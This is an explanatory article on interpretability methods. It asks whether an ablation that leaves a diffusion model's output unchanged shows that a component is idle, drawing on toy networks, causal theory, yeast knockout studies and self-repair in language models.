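# Does an ablation that leaves the output unchanged show that a component of a diffusion model is idle?

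## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what an ablation changes

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random numbers and removing noise in small steps, guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image all work this way. To learn what a component of the network does, researchers often disable it by overwriting its internal values or blocking its influence on the rest of the network, then compare the resulting image with the one the untouched network makes. This is called an ablation.

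Sometimes ablating a part of the network hardly changes the picture. Whether this shows that the part does nothing depends on how the network turns noise into an image, what the researcher put in the part's place, and what counts as an unchanged picture.

### From noise to picture

Training runs the process backwards. The developers take a real image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix the two:

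$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the largest $t$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts the noise $\epsilon$ well. This method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

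Generation is then a loop, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes in its simplest form. It starts from pure noise $x_T$. The network predicts the noise in $x_T$, and a fixed rule, the sampler, uses that prediction to remove a little of it, which gives $x_{T-1}$. That result goes back into the same network, and the process repeats until it reaches $x_0$. The network is called the backbone, and the sequence of partly denoised images is called the trajectory.

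Newer models often predict a velocity instead of the noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, connects image and noise by a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and trains the backbone to predict the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$. The sampler takes a short step in the opposite direction, computes a new prediction and repeats. The choice of target matters little for ablation, because *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that simple arithmetic converts a prediction of noise, clean image or velocity into either of the others, given the noisy image and $t$.

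What does matter is that the loop feeds on its own output. Write $f$ for the backbone, $c$ for the prompt and $S$ for the sampler's rule:

$$x_{t-1} = S\big(x_t,\; f(x_t, t, c),\; t\big)$$

Removing a part of $f$ at one step changes $x_{t-1}$, so every later call of the backbone receives a changed input, even if the researcher has restored the part. Later steps may correct the change or amplify it. The same ablation can also have different effects early and late in the loop, because coarse features form first and fine detail later, as the noise decreases.

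Most text-to-image systems add a complication called classifier-free guidance. At each step the backbone makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

with a scale $s$ above 1. Suppose an ablation shifts both predictions by the same amount $\delta$. The guided prediction then shifts by $\delta$ as well. If the ablation shifts only the prediction with the prompt, the guided one shifts by $s\delta$. A part that handles the prompt therefore has its effect multiplied, and a part that acts alike in both calls does not.

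*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the loop from pixels to a compressed space, where it now usually runs. A separate network, an autoencoder, shrinks images to small arrays for training, and its decoder expands the finished array back into a picture. In a typical setting, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes an array of 32 by 32 positions with 4 numbers each. Ablations of the backbone don't change the decoder.

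### The backbone: U-Net or transformer

The U-Net was the standard backbone for years. It is mainly convolutional, meaning it computes each position from its neighbours. It shrinks the array in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. At the lower resolutions it contains attention layers, described below, and in text-to-image versions the prompt enters through some of these. SDXL, an earlier Stable Diffusion model, has a U-Net.

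In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture used in large language models, and called the result a diffusion transformer, or DiT. The network cuts the compressed array into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a long vector of numbers. A 32 by 32 array cut into 2 by 2 patches gives 256 tokens. The tokens pass through a stack of identical blocks, 28 in the largest version, each with an attention layer and a small feed-forward network (MLP). A final layer turns the tokens into a prediction for the whole array.

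No block in this stack replaces what it receives. It computes something and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + g_\ell\, F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the tokens on entering block $\ell$, $F_\ell$ stands for the block's computation and $g_\ell$ for a learned scale. The running sum is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of language models, describe it as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds to, so that the output of any component can reach any later one. (A few of its channels can carry values far larger than the rest, the massive activations.) For ablation the sum has a convenient consequence. If a researcher sets a block's contribution to zero, the network does not break in two: $h_\ell$ simply travels on to the next block. The design of the DiT even starts from there, because Peebles and Xie set the scales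 to zero at the beginning of training, and each block first passes on exactly what it gets.

Their network could be guided only by class labels such as "dog", and Esser and colleagues extended it to full prompts. A frozen, pretrained language encoder turns the prompt into text tokens, which pass through the backbone alongside the image tokens. The backbone uses separate weights for the two kinds of token throughout, and they interact only in the attention layers. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading image models now use this multimodal version, the MM-DiT.

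### Attention

Attention is the operation by which tokens exchange information. Each token $i$ produces three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values,

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The function that turns the scores $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ into weights is the softmax. A layer runs many such operations side by side, each with its own learned projections, and each of them is an attention head.

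In a U-Net's cross-attention, the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text, so information flows only from text to image. An MM-DiT instead uses joint attention, which puts text and image tokens in one sequence where every token can attend to every other. *Seg4Diff* (2025) separates the four pairings this creates: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. Because text tokens also take in information from the image, their content changes from block to block and from step to step. Deleting a text token at the input therefore removes different information than deleting it halfway through the stack of blocks.

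The softmax weights of a query always add up to one, so they must be distributed among the tokens even when the other tokens contain nothing useful for that query. Often much of the weight goes to an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content would suggest. Some networks have extra register tokens, which carry no image patch and can receive this weight instead.

Because of the same constraint, the two natural ways to remove a token $s$ from attention are not equivalent. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on $s$, $v_s$ its value vector, and $\bar o$ the average of the other value vectors, using their own weights rescaled to sum to one. The normal output is $\alpha v_s + (1-\alpha)\bar o$. If the researcher blocks the score, lowering it until the weight is zero, the softmax redistributes that weight to the other tokens and the output becomes $\bar o$, a change of $\alpha(\bar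 o - v_s)$. If the researcher instead sets the value vector to zero and keeps the weights, the output becomes $(1-\alpha)\bar o$, a change of $-\alpha v_s$.

If a token receives half the attention weight and its value vector is already zero, zeroing the value changes nothing, while blocking the score doubles the layer's output. Both experiments can be described as "removing the token", but only the first gives a null result, meaning that the chosen measure shows no detectable or no important change after the ablation.

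### What takes the place of the removed part

The example is a special case of a general choice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write an ablation in the notation of causal inference:

$$F(x) = M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde a)\big)$$

$M$ is the model, $x$ the input, $a$ an internal activation and $\tilde a$ the substitute. The "do" means that the researcher sets $a$ to $\tilde a$, whatever the network would have computed. Everything upstream of $a$ stays the same, and the network recomputes everything downstream. The result of the experiment is the difference between $F(x)$ and $M(x)$. Every ablation needs a substitute because the next layer has to take some number as input.

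The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero. This tests whether the network can do without everything the component supplies, including whatever is the same for every input. But the component may never output zero in normal use. Later layers then receive values that were absent in training, and the model's output can suffer for that reason alone. Replacing the component's output with Gaussian noise has the same drawback.

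Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps the constant part of the output, so it tests only whether the variation from one input to the next matters. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, replaces the output with the value it had on some other input. This tests whether the component's information about the current input matters. The later layers still get the kind of value they normally receive, though it may be inconsistent with the other components' outputs.

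Miller and colleagues give a case in which these questions have opposite answers. They compiled a tiny transformer from a known program instead of training it, so its workings are known. At each position in a string, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. It uses one connection, from the input to an attention layer, only for the position of each token, which is the same for every string. Resampling the connection from another string therefore changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys the position information and the program fails. Neither test is faulty, even though only zeroing shows that the program needs the connection.

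In trained networks, the choice of substitute can also outweigh the effect of the component itself. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) attribute the damage from an ablation to two causes: the loss of the information the neuron supplied, and the noise from pushing the network out of its usual range. They replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in several models. The language model Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 48% with zeros, just under 50% with mean values, and between 18% and 27% with values taken from random inputs (resampling), depending on the kind of random text. In a vision transformer that classifies photographs, accuracy fell from 80% to just under 49% with either zeros or means, and to 39% with resampling. The random inputs were nonsense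 strings, random pixels or machine-written text, which are much more disruptive than swapping one sensible prompt for another, so these results are not evidence against resampling in general. They do show that the size of a performance drop depends on the substitute as well as the component.

In a diffusion model, unlike a language model, mean ablation requires choosing whether to average a component's output over all denoising steps or separately for each step. The same component runs at every step, on inputs that range from pure noise to a nearly finished picture. Averaging over all steps removes the information about the current noise level from the component's output, while averaging separately for each step keeps it.

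The researcher must also decide whether to replace a component's output for every later component that uses it, or only along the connection to one of them. Miller and colleagues tried such variations on a well-known circuit in GPT-2, a set of components said to be enough to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In the original test, which ablated everything outside the circuit, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Other reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below zero.

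### Three ways for a picture to stay the same

Image generation starts from random noise, so a new seed gives a new picture even if the network is unchanged. Careful studies therefore use seed-matched comparisons, in which they generate each picture with and without the ablation from the same prompt and starting noise. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, first checked that their setup introduced no differences of its own. They made 100 pairs with the ablation code installed but switched off, and the pictures in each pair matched in every pixel. After such a check, any difference that appears when the ablation is on comes from the ablation.

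"The output did not change" can then mean that each seed gives the same pixels as before. It can also mean that the model draws from the same distribution of images, though a given seed may now give a different image. Or it can mean that the images get the same average score on some measure of quality.

These claims differ greatly in strength. If every seed and prompt gives the same pixels, the distribution is the same, and if the distribution is the same for every prompt, so is the average of any score computed from picture and prompt. The reverse implications do not hold. Lai and colleagues illustrate the gap between pixels and distribution by proving that a given diffusion model has a whole family of samplers, from a fully deterministic one to others that inject fresh noise along the way, which all produce the same distribution of images in the ideal case of exact predictions and very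 small steps. Switching samplers changes the individual pictures but not the distribution. The gap between distribution and score is even wider. A model that drew the same excellent dog for every request for a dog could keep its average score or even raise it.

Each of the automatic measures in common use answers to one of these meanings, and each is blind to something.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
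|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T | Picture and prompt, as the similarity of their codes in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions | Wrong counts, swapped colours or positions; any change the prompt does not mention |
| ImageReward | Picture and prompt, through a model trained to imitate human preferences | Faults to which that model is insensitive; loss of variety |
| HPS-v2 | The same kind of thing, with a different model and different human choices as training data | The same; it stands in for human judges and does not replace them |
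| LPIPS | Two pictures, by their distance in the features of a vision network; 0 means identical | Whether the new picture is worse or merely different |
| FID | Two sets of pictures, by the mean and covariance of their features | Which picture belongs to which prompt; changes that leave mean and covariance alone |

CLIP-T, ImageReward and HPS-v2 are proxy scores, and studies usually report their average change over many prompts. That average always differs slightly from zero, so researchers have to decide how small a change counts as no change. Wu and Summa treated changes in CLIP-T of less than 0.002 as negligible, a margin they based on how much the score varies when only the seed changes. LPIPS is used to compare pairs of images generated from the same seed.

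FID needs more careful interpretation than the others. It usually compares generated pictures with real photographs, and Peebles and Xie, who used 50,000 generated images, reported a best value of 2.27. Ablation studies often use it to compare pictures generated with and without the ablation, in which case it measures how far the distribution has moved rather than image quality. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of pictures. Wu and Summa got an FID of 115 between two sets generated by the same model with the same settings but different seeds, even though both sets came from the same distribution. A large FID in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the distribution has moved, unless the study also reports the FID produced by changing only the seed.

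### What it means for a component to be idle

A null result reports what happened in one experiment. The claim people want to draw from it is about the component: that it is functionally idle. A component is functionally idle if it makes no difference to a stated outcome, over a stated range of inputs and denoising steps, whatever the state of the other components. In the notation above, with $Y$ for the outcome, $a$ for the component and $b$ for the others, this requires

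$$Y\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a=\tilde a,\; b=\beta)\big) = Y\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(b=\beta)\big)$$

for every input $x$ in the range (prompt and starting noise together), every substitute $\tilde a$ under consideration and every state $\beta$ in which the others might be, with the ablation at any of the steps in question.

Whether a component counts as idle can depend on which outcome is measured. For the prompt "a photo of a dog", a component that determines whether the dog faces left or right may have no effect on CLIP-T, but it does affect the picture's layout. Wu and Summa state that ablations like theirs can refute the claim that a part is necessary for the outcomes they measured, but do not settle whether it is necessary for everything else the model can do. They also limit their claims to the trained network. A part may have been useful during training, for instance by keeping the learning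 stable, and have no function afterwards.

Whether a component looks idle also depends on which inputs and steps the ablation covers. A component that helps draw lettering will look idle if none of the prompts involve lettering. One that sets the composition in the first few steps will look idle if the ablation begins at the tenth step.

The clause about the other components is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, each write a 1 into the residual stream when the prompt describes something red, and a later layer produces red if the larger of the two numbers is 1. Removing only $a$ or only $b$ leaves the larger number at 1, so every pixel stays the same. Removing both eliminates the red. Each single ablation therefore gives a null result, but neither component is idle, because the red depends on each one once the other is removed.

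Only a joint ablation, which removes both components at once, reveals this, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Li and Subramani count attention heads and MLP blocks as the components of their language models. Their smallest model has 234 components, which makes 27,261 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

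## What follows, and what does not, when an ablation changes nothing

The usual inference from a null result is "We removed C and Y stayed the same, so C does nothing." This argument has a single premise.

- Premise: on the tested inputs, ablating C left the measured outcome Y unchanged.
- Conclusion: C does nothing.

The conclusion goes much further than the premise. To reach it, an author must assume that the measure would have detected any change worth knowing about, that the substitute removed what C supplies, and that the tested prompts, seeds and denoising steps are typical of the rest. The author must also assume that C would still make no difference if other components were in a different state. Even if all of these assumptions hold, the argument shows only that C does nothing for Y.

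Some of these assumptions are easy to check. For instance, ablating a component that everyone agrees is important shows whether the measure responds to damage. The assumption about the other components is harder to check, because it concerns altered versions of the network that nobody has run.

A null result shows that C was not necessary for Y under the conditions of the test. If a model with C ablated still matches pictures to the tested prompts, then the claim that it cannot do so without C is false for those prompts. But C may still contribute a good deal when it is intact.

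### Toy networks with the same ablation record

The two components that each signal red, in the earlier example, give the same record under single ablations as a part that really does nothing. Take three units, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with the value 1, and an output

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

The unit $c$ has no connection to the output. Ablating a unit means setting it to 0. With all units intact, $y = \min(1, 2) = 1$. Ablating either $a$ or $b$ alone gives $y = \min(1, 1) = 1$, and ablating $c$ alone also leaves $y$ at 1. The single ablations therefore don't distinguish the two units that produce the output from the one that has no influence on it. Ablating $a$ and $b$ together gives $y = 0$, whereas ablating $c$ together with either of them still gives $y = 1$.

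If a third working unit is added, so that $y = \min(1, a + b + d)$ with all three at 1, even ablating two units at once leaves $y$ unchanged, and $y$ falls only when all three are removed.

Redundancy of this kind is one way for a working part to escape detection. Small changes to the formula produce others:

| Network | Rule | Intact | Without $a$ | Without $b$ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
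| Redundant pair | $y=\min(1,a+b)$, with $a=b=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | $y=\max(a,b)$, with $a=1$ and $b=1-a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancelling pair | $y=1+a-b$, with $a=b=1$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unconnected pair | $y=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the backup network, $b$ reads $a$ and switches on only when $a$ is 0. During a normal run $b$ is 0, so recording its activation shows no activity and ablating it has no effect. Yet $y$ survives the loss of $a$ because of $b$. The outputs match those of the redundant pair in all four experiments, so even the joint ablation doesn't distinguish the two designs. The difference appears only if the researcher also records $b$ while $a$ is ablated. In the redundant pair $b$ stays at 1, while in the backup network it rises from 0 to 1. Language models show measurable compensation of the kind in the backup network.

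In the cancelling pair, removing $a$ lowers the output $y$ and removing $b$ raises it, but removing both leaves $y$ unchanged. Ablating a large group at once to save time could therefore give a null result even if every member has an effect. Ablating a single component can also give a null result, if that component raises the output along one path and lowers it by the same amount through a later component.

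A unit may also matter only for rare inputs. Suppose that one prompt in 200 is for an image with lettering and that the unit matters only for those prompts. A test on 100 random prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of them ($0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$). More generally, if the ablation changes nothing on $n$ random prompts, the unit could still matter for up to about $3/n$ of all prompts, at 95% confidence. For 300 prompts, that limit is about one in a hundred.

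Averaging hides rare effects even when the test includes them. Suppose 0.5% of the prompts ask for lettering, and losing the unit lowers CLIP-T by 0.1 on those prompts and by nothing elsewhere. The average over all prompts then falls by 0.0005, a quarter of the 0.002 that Wu and Summa treated as negligible. Their margin is sensible for a claim about average prompts, but a change within it does not show that the unit is idle on every prompt.

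### Removing a part, or keeping only that part

A second experiment separates $a$ from $c$ in the first toy network, and it takes only one run per unit. The researcher removes every unit except the one being tested. The output is $y = 1$ when only $a$ or only $b$ is left, and $y = 0$ when only $c$ is left. This tests sufficiency, which means whether one unit alone is enough for the outcome. Miller and colleagues ran this type of test in their circuit experiments on GPT-2.

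Removing a unit can fail to reveal its role when another unit can substitute for it. The keep-only test avoids this problem but overlooks units that need each other. Suppose the output is $y = \min(a, b)$, so that both units have to be on. Keeping only one of them gives 0, which would make each look useless, even though removing either one also takes $y$ to 0 and so shows that it matters.

A variant of the sufficiency test copies a component's value from a run with a different outcome, to test whether that value alone is enough to produce that outcome. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out how far the results of this kind of patching can differ from those of removal. His model network adds up the contributions of several components, and the sign of the total is its decision. Suppose such a network has three components, each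 contributing $+1$ on input A and $-0.5$ on input B, and a fixed offset adds $0.5$ to the total. The total is then $3.5$ on A and $-1$ on B.

In the run on B, replacing any one of the three components' $-0.5$ with the $+1$ it had on A moves the total from $-1$ to $0.5$ and flips the decision. Setting any one component to zero moves the total only to $-0.5$, so the decision stands. Removing components one at a time therefore suggests that none of them controls the decision, even though patching suggests that each one does. Setting all three to zero leaves only the offset of $0.5$, which flips the decision.

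Khemais proves that the disagreement between patching and zeroing is general. Patching shifts the total by the difference between a component's values on the two inputs, whereas zeroing shifts it by the value on the current input alone, and neither shift limits the size of the other. He attributes the pattern to redundancy, but part of it also comes from the substituted values, since patching moves each component three times as far as zeroing does. The formulas for these shifts are exact only where contributions add up. In a real transformer, removing an attention head also changes what the following MLP receives, and he derives a separate correction for that. Still, the example shows that a null result from zeroing does not predict the result of patching.

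### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers had already met these difficulties, because the simple ablation test rests on the same idea as the simplest theory of causation. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts from the idea that a cause is "something that makes a difference", compared with what would have happened without it. If two events $c$ and $e$ both happened, and $e$ would not have happened without $c$, then $c$ is a cause of $e$. Lewis accepts this inference but rejects its converse, because $c$ can be a cause of $e$ even if $e$ would have happened some other way without $c$. Concluding from a null result that C does nothing relies on the converse.

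The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the usual counterexample, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, who sees A pull the trigger, holds his fire. B would have fired if A had not, so the death does not depend on A's shot, even though A caused it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and they call B's aiming a pre-empted potential cause.

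Lewis dealt with this by looking at the steps between A's action and the death. The bullet in mid-air depends on A, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then B has given up his shot. Lewis counts a chain of such dependences as causation even when the last event doesn't depend directly on the first.

The same idea gives a usable experiment for the backup network. Suppose $a$ passes its value to the output through an intermediate unit $m = a$, so that $y = \max(m, b)$, and $b$ still turns on when $a$ is 0. Ablating $a$ turns on $b$, so $y$ stays at 1. Ablating $m$ leaves $a$ at 1, so $b$ stays off and $y$ drops to 0. Cutting the path from $a$ to the output while $b$ still receives the normal value of $a$ can therefore reveal an effect that ablating $a$ hides.

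Looking at intermediate steps doesn't help with the redundant pair, because both units are on and both contributions reach the output. This is a case of overdetermination, as when two assassins shoot at the same moment and either bullet would have killed. Lewis set such cases aside because people have no clear judgement about which shot was the cause. Engineers can't set them aside so easily, since trained networks may well contain duplicate units.

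John Mackie had proposed a different analysis in the 1960s. When a short circuit burns down a house, the short circuit alone was not enough, because there also had to be something flammable nearby. It was also not necessary, since lightning could have started the fire. But the short circuit and the flammable material together were enough, and the flammable material would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

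The analysis distinguishes duplicate components from disconnected ones. Each of the two components that signal red is enough for red when combined with the layer that reads the signal, and that combination fails without the component. A disconnected unit is never a needed part of a sufficient combination. To show that a component is idle on this criterion, a researcher would have to look for combinations that produce the outcome with the component and fail without it, and find none.

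Lewis objected that theories of this kind have trouble telling a real cause from a pre-empted one. B's readiness to shoot if A fails is part of a situation that guarantees the death, so these theories may count B as a cause even though he never fired. That is a serious fault when the question is who killed the dictator, but it is close to what we want when the question is whether a component is functionally idle. A backup that never acted in a given run contributed nothing to that image, but deleting it would still remove a safeguard.

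According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach that now dominates the field writes the situation as a system of equations, much like the toy networks here. Most such theories look for dependence within a suitably altered model, according to Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known version, in which the investigator can fix other variables at chosen values before testing whether changing the suspected cause changes the effect. In the redundant pair, $y$ depends on $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 0. No setting of $a$ and $b$ makes $y$ depend on the disconnected unit $c$.

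Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation allows a variable to be tested while other variables are set to values they did not actually take. Joint ablation does the same with network components, and it matches the clause about other components in the definition of "functionally idle". Halpern and Pearl restrict which values the investigator may choose, and ablation studies need a restriction too, because almost any connected component will make some difference to something if the rest of the network is pushed far enough outside its normal range. A claim that a component is idle should therefore name the states of the other components that it covers, for example the normal run and every run in which one other block is ablated.

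### Two meanings of "function"

The disagreement over null results is partly about the word "function", and two accounts from the 1970s separate its meanings. Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump if the capacity in question is the circulation of blood, but its sound also has a function if a doctor is interested in how the body can be examined through the chest wall. Larry Wright defines a part's function as the effect that explains why the part is there. On his account, the heart's function is to pump and not to make a sound, because only the pumping explains why hearts exist.

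Ablating a component of a finished model tests whether it has a function in Cummins's sense, that is, whether the component now contributes to a stated capacity, such as following the prompt. Wright's sense concerns the model's history. The developers chose the architecture, often because models with a certain component trained faster or more reliably than models without it. Training then gave the weights their values because those values lowered the training error.

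A component's effect on the finished network's output can differ from its purpose. If its only use was to keep training stable, ablating it in the finished network will correctly show no effect, but a developer who therefore left it out of the next model could find that training fails. Experiments with register tokens have to separate whether the tokens affect the finished network's output from whether they were needed in training. A component may also happen to tint every picture slightly blue. Ablation will reveal this effect on colour, although neither training nor the developers put the component there for that purpose.

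Even in the finished network, showing that a component contributes to the output doesn't show what it contributes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (whether a component contributes) from causal role (what it contributes). An intervention that changes the output shows that the component is relevant, but several different accounts of its operation may predict the same change. They recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs, then deriving where and when an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same. This also helps in interpreting null results. For example, if a head carries the colour of the second object in the prompt, ablating it should damage the output for two-object prompts but not for one-object prompts. A null result on two-object prompts therefore counts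 against that hypothesis, whereas the claim that the head "does something" makes no definite prediction to test.

### Knockouts and lesions in biology

Biologists have been removing parts from working systems for much longer and on a larger scale. A consortium of laboratories built a collection of baker's yeast strains that each lack exactly one gene. *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* reports that the cell needs 1,105 of its genes to live in a rich medium with glucose. About 5,000 strains in the collection survive their deletion, so by this test more than four-fifths of the genes are dispensable.

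Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, repeated the test in 1,144 assays that exposed the strains to various chemicals or environmental stresses. About 80% of deletions have no obvious consequence in rich medium, but 97% had a measurable effect on growth in at least one assay. A gene that yeast can survive without therefore usually still has a function.

Some of the 97% may be due to chance, because a gene tested more than a thousand times may show an effect by accident. A later and much larger compilation has the same problem. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) collected 14,495 screens from 531 publications and found that virtually every gene had at least one strong effect, defined as a value more than three standard deviations from the typical strain. But the median gene had a strong effect in only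 0.6% of the screens, and for the least responsive tenth of genes the figure was below 0.3%. Normally distributed noise alone would produce 0.27%, so for that bottom tenth, one strong effect is hardly evidence that the gene matters. The better-supported conclusion is that most genes matter under some condition, usually a rare one.

An example from yeast shows why a part can look dispensable. Yeast can make the amino acid tryptophan or import it from its surroundings, so a strain that cannot make tryptophan still grows in a medium that contains it. In the cold or under high pressure, the cell makes less of its main import protein, and the same strain stops growing. Turco and colleagues found that strains with a defect in making tryptophan, or the substance it is made from, were also sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, and they infer that these chemicals disturb the uptake or use of tryptophan. Each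 condition that impairs import acts as a second ablation, combined with the strain's inability to make tryptophan.

Geneticists also delete genes in pairs. When the cell survives either deletion alone but not both together, they call the pair synthetically lethal and usually take the result as a sign of parallel or compensating pathways. *Mapping Genetically Compensatory Pathways from Synthetic Lethal Interactions in Yeast* counts 9,376 such pairs, involving 2,348 genes, in a public database as of August 2007. The commentary *mSphere of Influence* describes a network of gene interactions based on about 23 million gene pairs.

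Genes differ from the components of a diffusion model in a way that makes idle components more plausible than idle genes. Mutations slowly destroy a gene that does nothing, so a gene that has survived in working order probably has a use. No comparable process removes unused parts from a diffusion model. Its developers fix the number of blocks, heads and channels in advance, and all of them remain in the finished network, whether or not they acquired a use during training. So although the yeast figures show that removing one gene at a time can miss most functions, they aren't evidence that most components of an image generator have a function.

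In animal experiments, the effect of disabling a brain region can change over time. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the bird's song at once, while permanently destroying the same region disrupted it only temporarily. Taken alone, the first result suggests that the region is needed for singing, and the second suggests that it isn't. Hu and colleagues explain that the first result is misleading because sudden silencing stops downstream circuits from working properly, even though the song does not depend on the silenced region itself.

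Overwriting an activation in a trained network is like the sudden silencing, since the weights have no chance to adapt. The equivalent of the bird's recovery would be to remove the component and continue training. If the effect of the ablation disappears after this retraining, that shows that the original network relied on the component and that another network can work without it.

Hu and colleagues also describe a mouse experiment that more closely resembles a diffusion model's loop. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a planning area carry activity that predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The two halves were partly redundant, and each could restore the other. A researcher who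 silenced only one half and looked only at the end of the wait would have recorded a null result. Ablating a component at a single denoising step can lead to the same error if the researcher compares only the finished pictures, because later steps may have repaired a disturbance that was clearly visible midway through the trajectory.

### What a null result can refute

An ablation that changes nothing is still informative. It is the right evidence against a claim that a model needs a component, and such claims are common. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (Li, Shang and Luo, 2026) gives a clear example with language models. In a design called FeatureGate, a small controller computes how strongly each block should act on each token, so the values vary with the text. To test whether the finished model needs this variation, Li and colleagues disabled the controller and gave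 each layer one fixed value. In seven models with 76 million parameters each, the fixed values kept 98.7% of the advantage that the controller's values had over a single value for the whole network. The models needed different strengths for different layers, but hardly any adjustment to the text.

Two features of the study make its null result more convincing. Before running the test, the researchers decided to count the increase in prediction error as practically small only if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was below 0.002. This avoids the common mistake of reporting "no significant difference" when the experiment was merely too small to find one. They also applied the same procedure to MUDDPythia, a model with a different kind of controller, and the error rose by 1.9 when they swapped the computed values between texts, so the procedure can detect dependence where it exists.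 They conclude only what they tested, that variation with the input is dispensable in FeatureGate, and make no claim about the rest of the controller's contribution.

It would also be wrong to attribute every null result to a hidden backup. If removing the component and its supposed backup together also changes nothing, someone can still propose a third copy, or a function on untested prompts. A hypothesis that can be adjusted to fit any result predicts nothing about the network. It becomes worth testing once someone names the backup or the kind of prompt on which the component matters. Naming the backup, for example, yields the prediction that removing both parts will do damage that removing either alone does not. Until then, a researcher who has tested a component on varied prompts, with several substitutes and together with its most likely partners, may reasonably treat it as idle for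 the outcomes measured.

An engineer who wants to delete a block to make generation faster does not need to know whether another block has taken over its job, as long as the pictures are good enough on the prompts that users send. But each further deletion has to be tested on the network that the earlier deletions have left behind. In the redundant pair, removing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both destroys it.

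How strongly a null result supports idleness depends on how often components that do matter produce one. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely beforehand that a component is idle or not, that an idle component always gives a null result, and that a working one does so with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of idleness after a null result is

$$P(\text{idle} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,q} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

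If only one working component in ten can be ablated without changing the output, an unchanged output raises the probability that a component is idle from 50% to 91%. If eight in ten can, roughly the rate for yeast genes in rich medium, the probability rises only to 56%, and the researcher has learned almost nothing. In a neural network, this fraction, $q$, depends on how much the components duplicate or replace one another, which researchers have measured most thoroughly in language models.

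## Language models that compensate for a removed part

Michel and colleagues (2019) showed that ablating individual attention heads in a trained transformer can do little harm to its performance. One possible explanation is that many heads are spare. Another, suggested by *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), is that later parts of the network change their output when a head is missing and make up some of the loss. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), without changing the weights. The more common it is, the weaker an unchanged output is as evidence that a component is idle.

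### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first well-documented case came from a circuit in GPT-2 that identifies which of two people receives something. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 model continues sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The usual measure of success is the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

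Three attention heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and write that name into the residual stream. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the other name, because other heads now contributed more. They listed eight of these heads as backup name movers.

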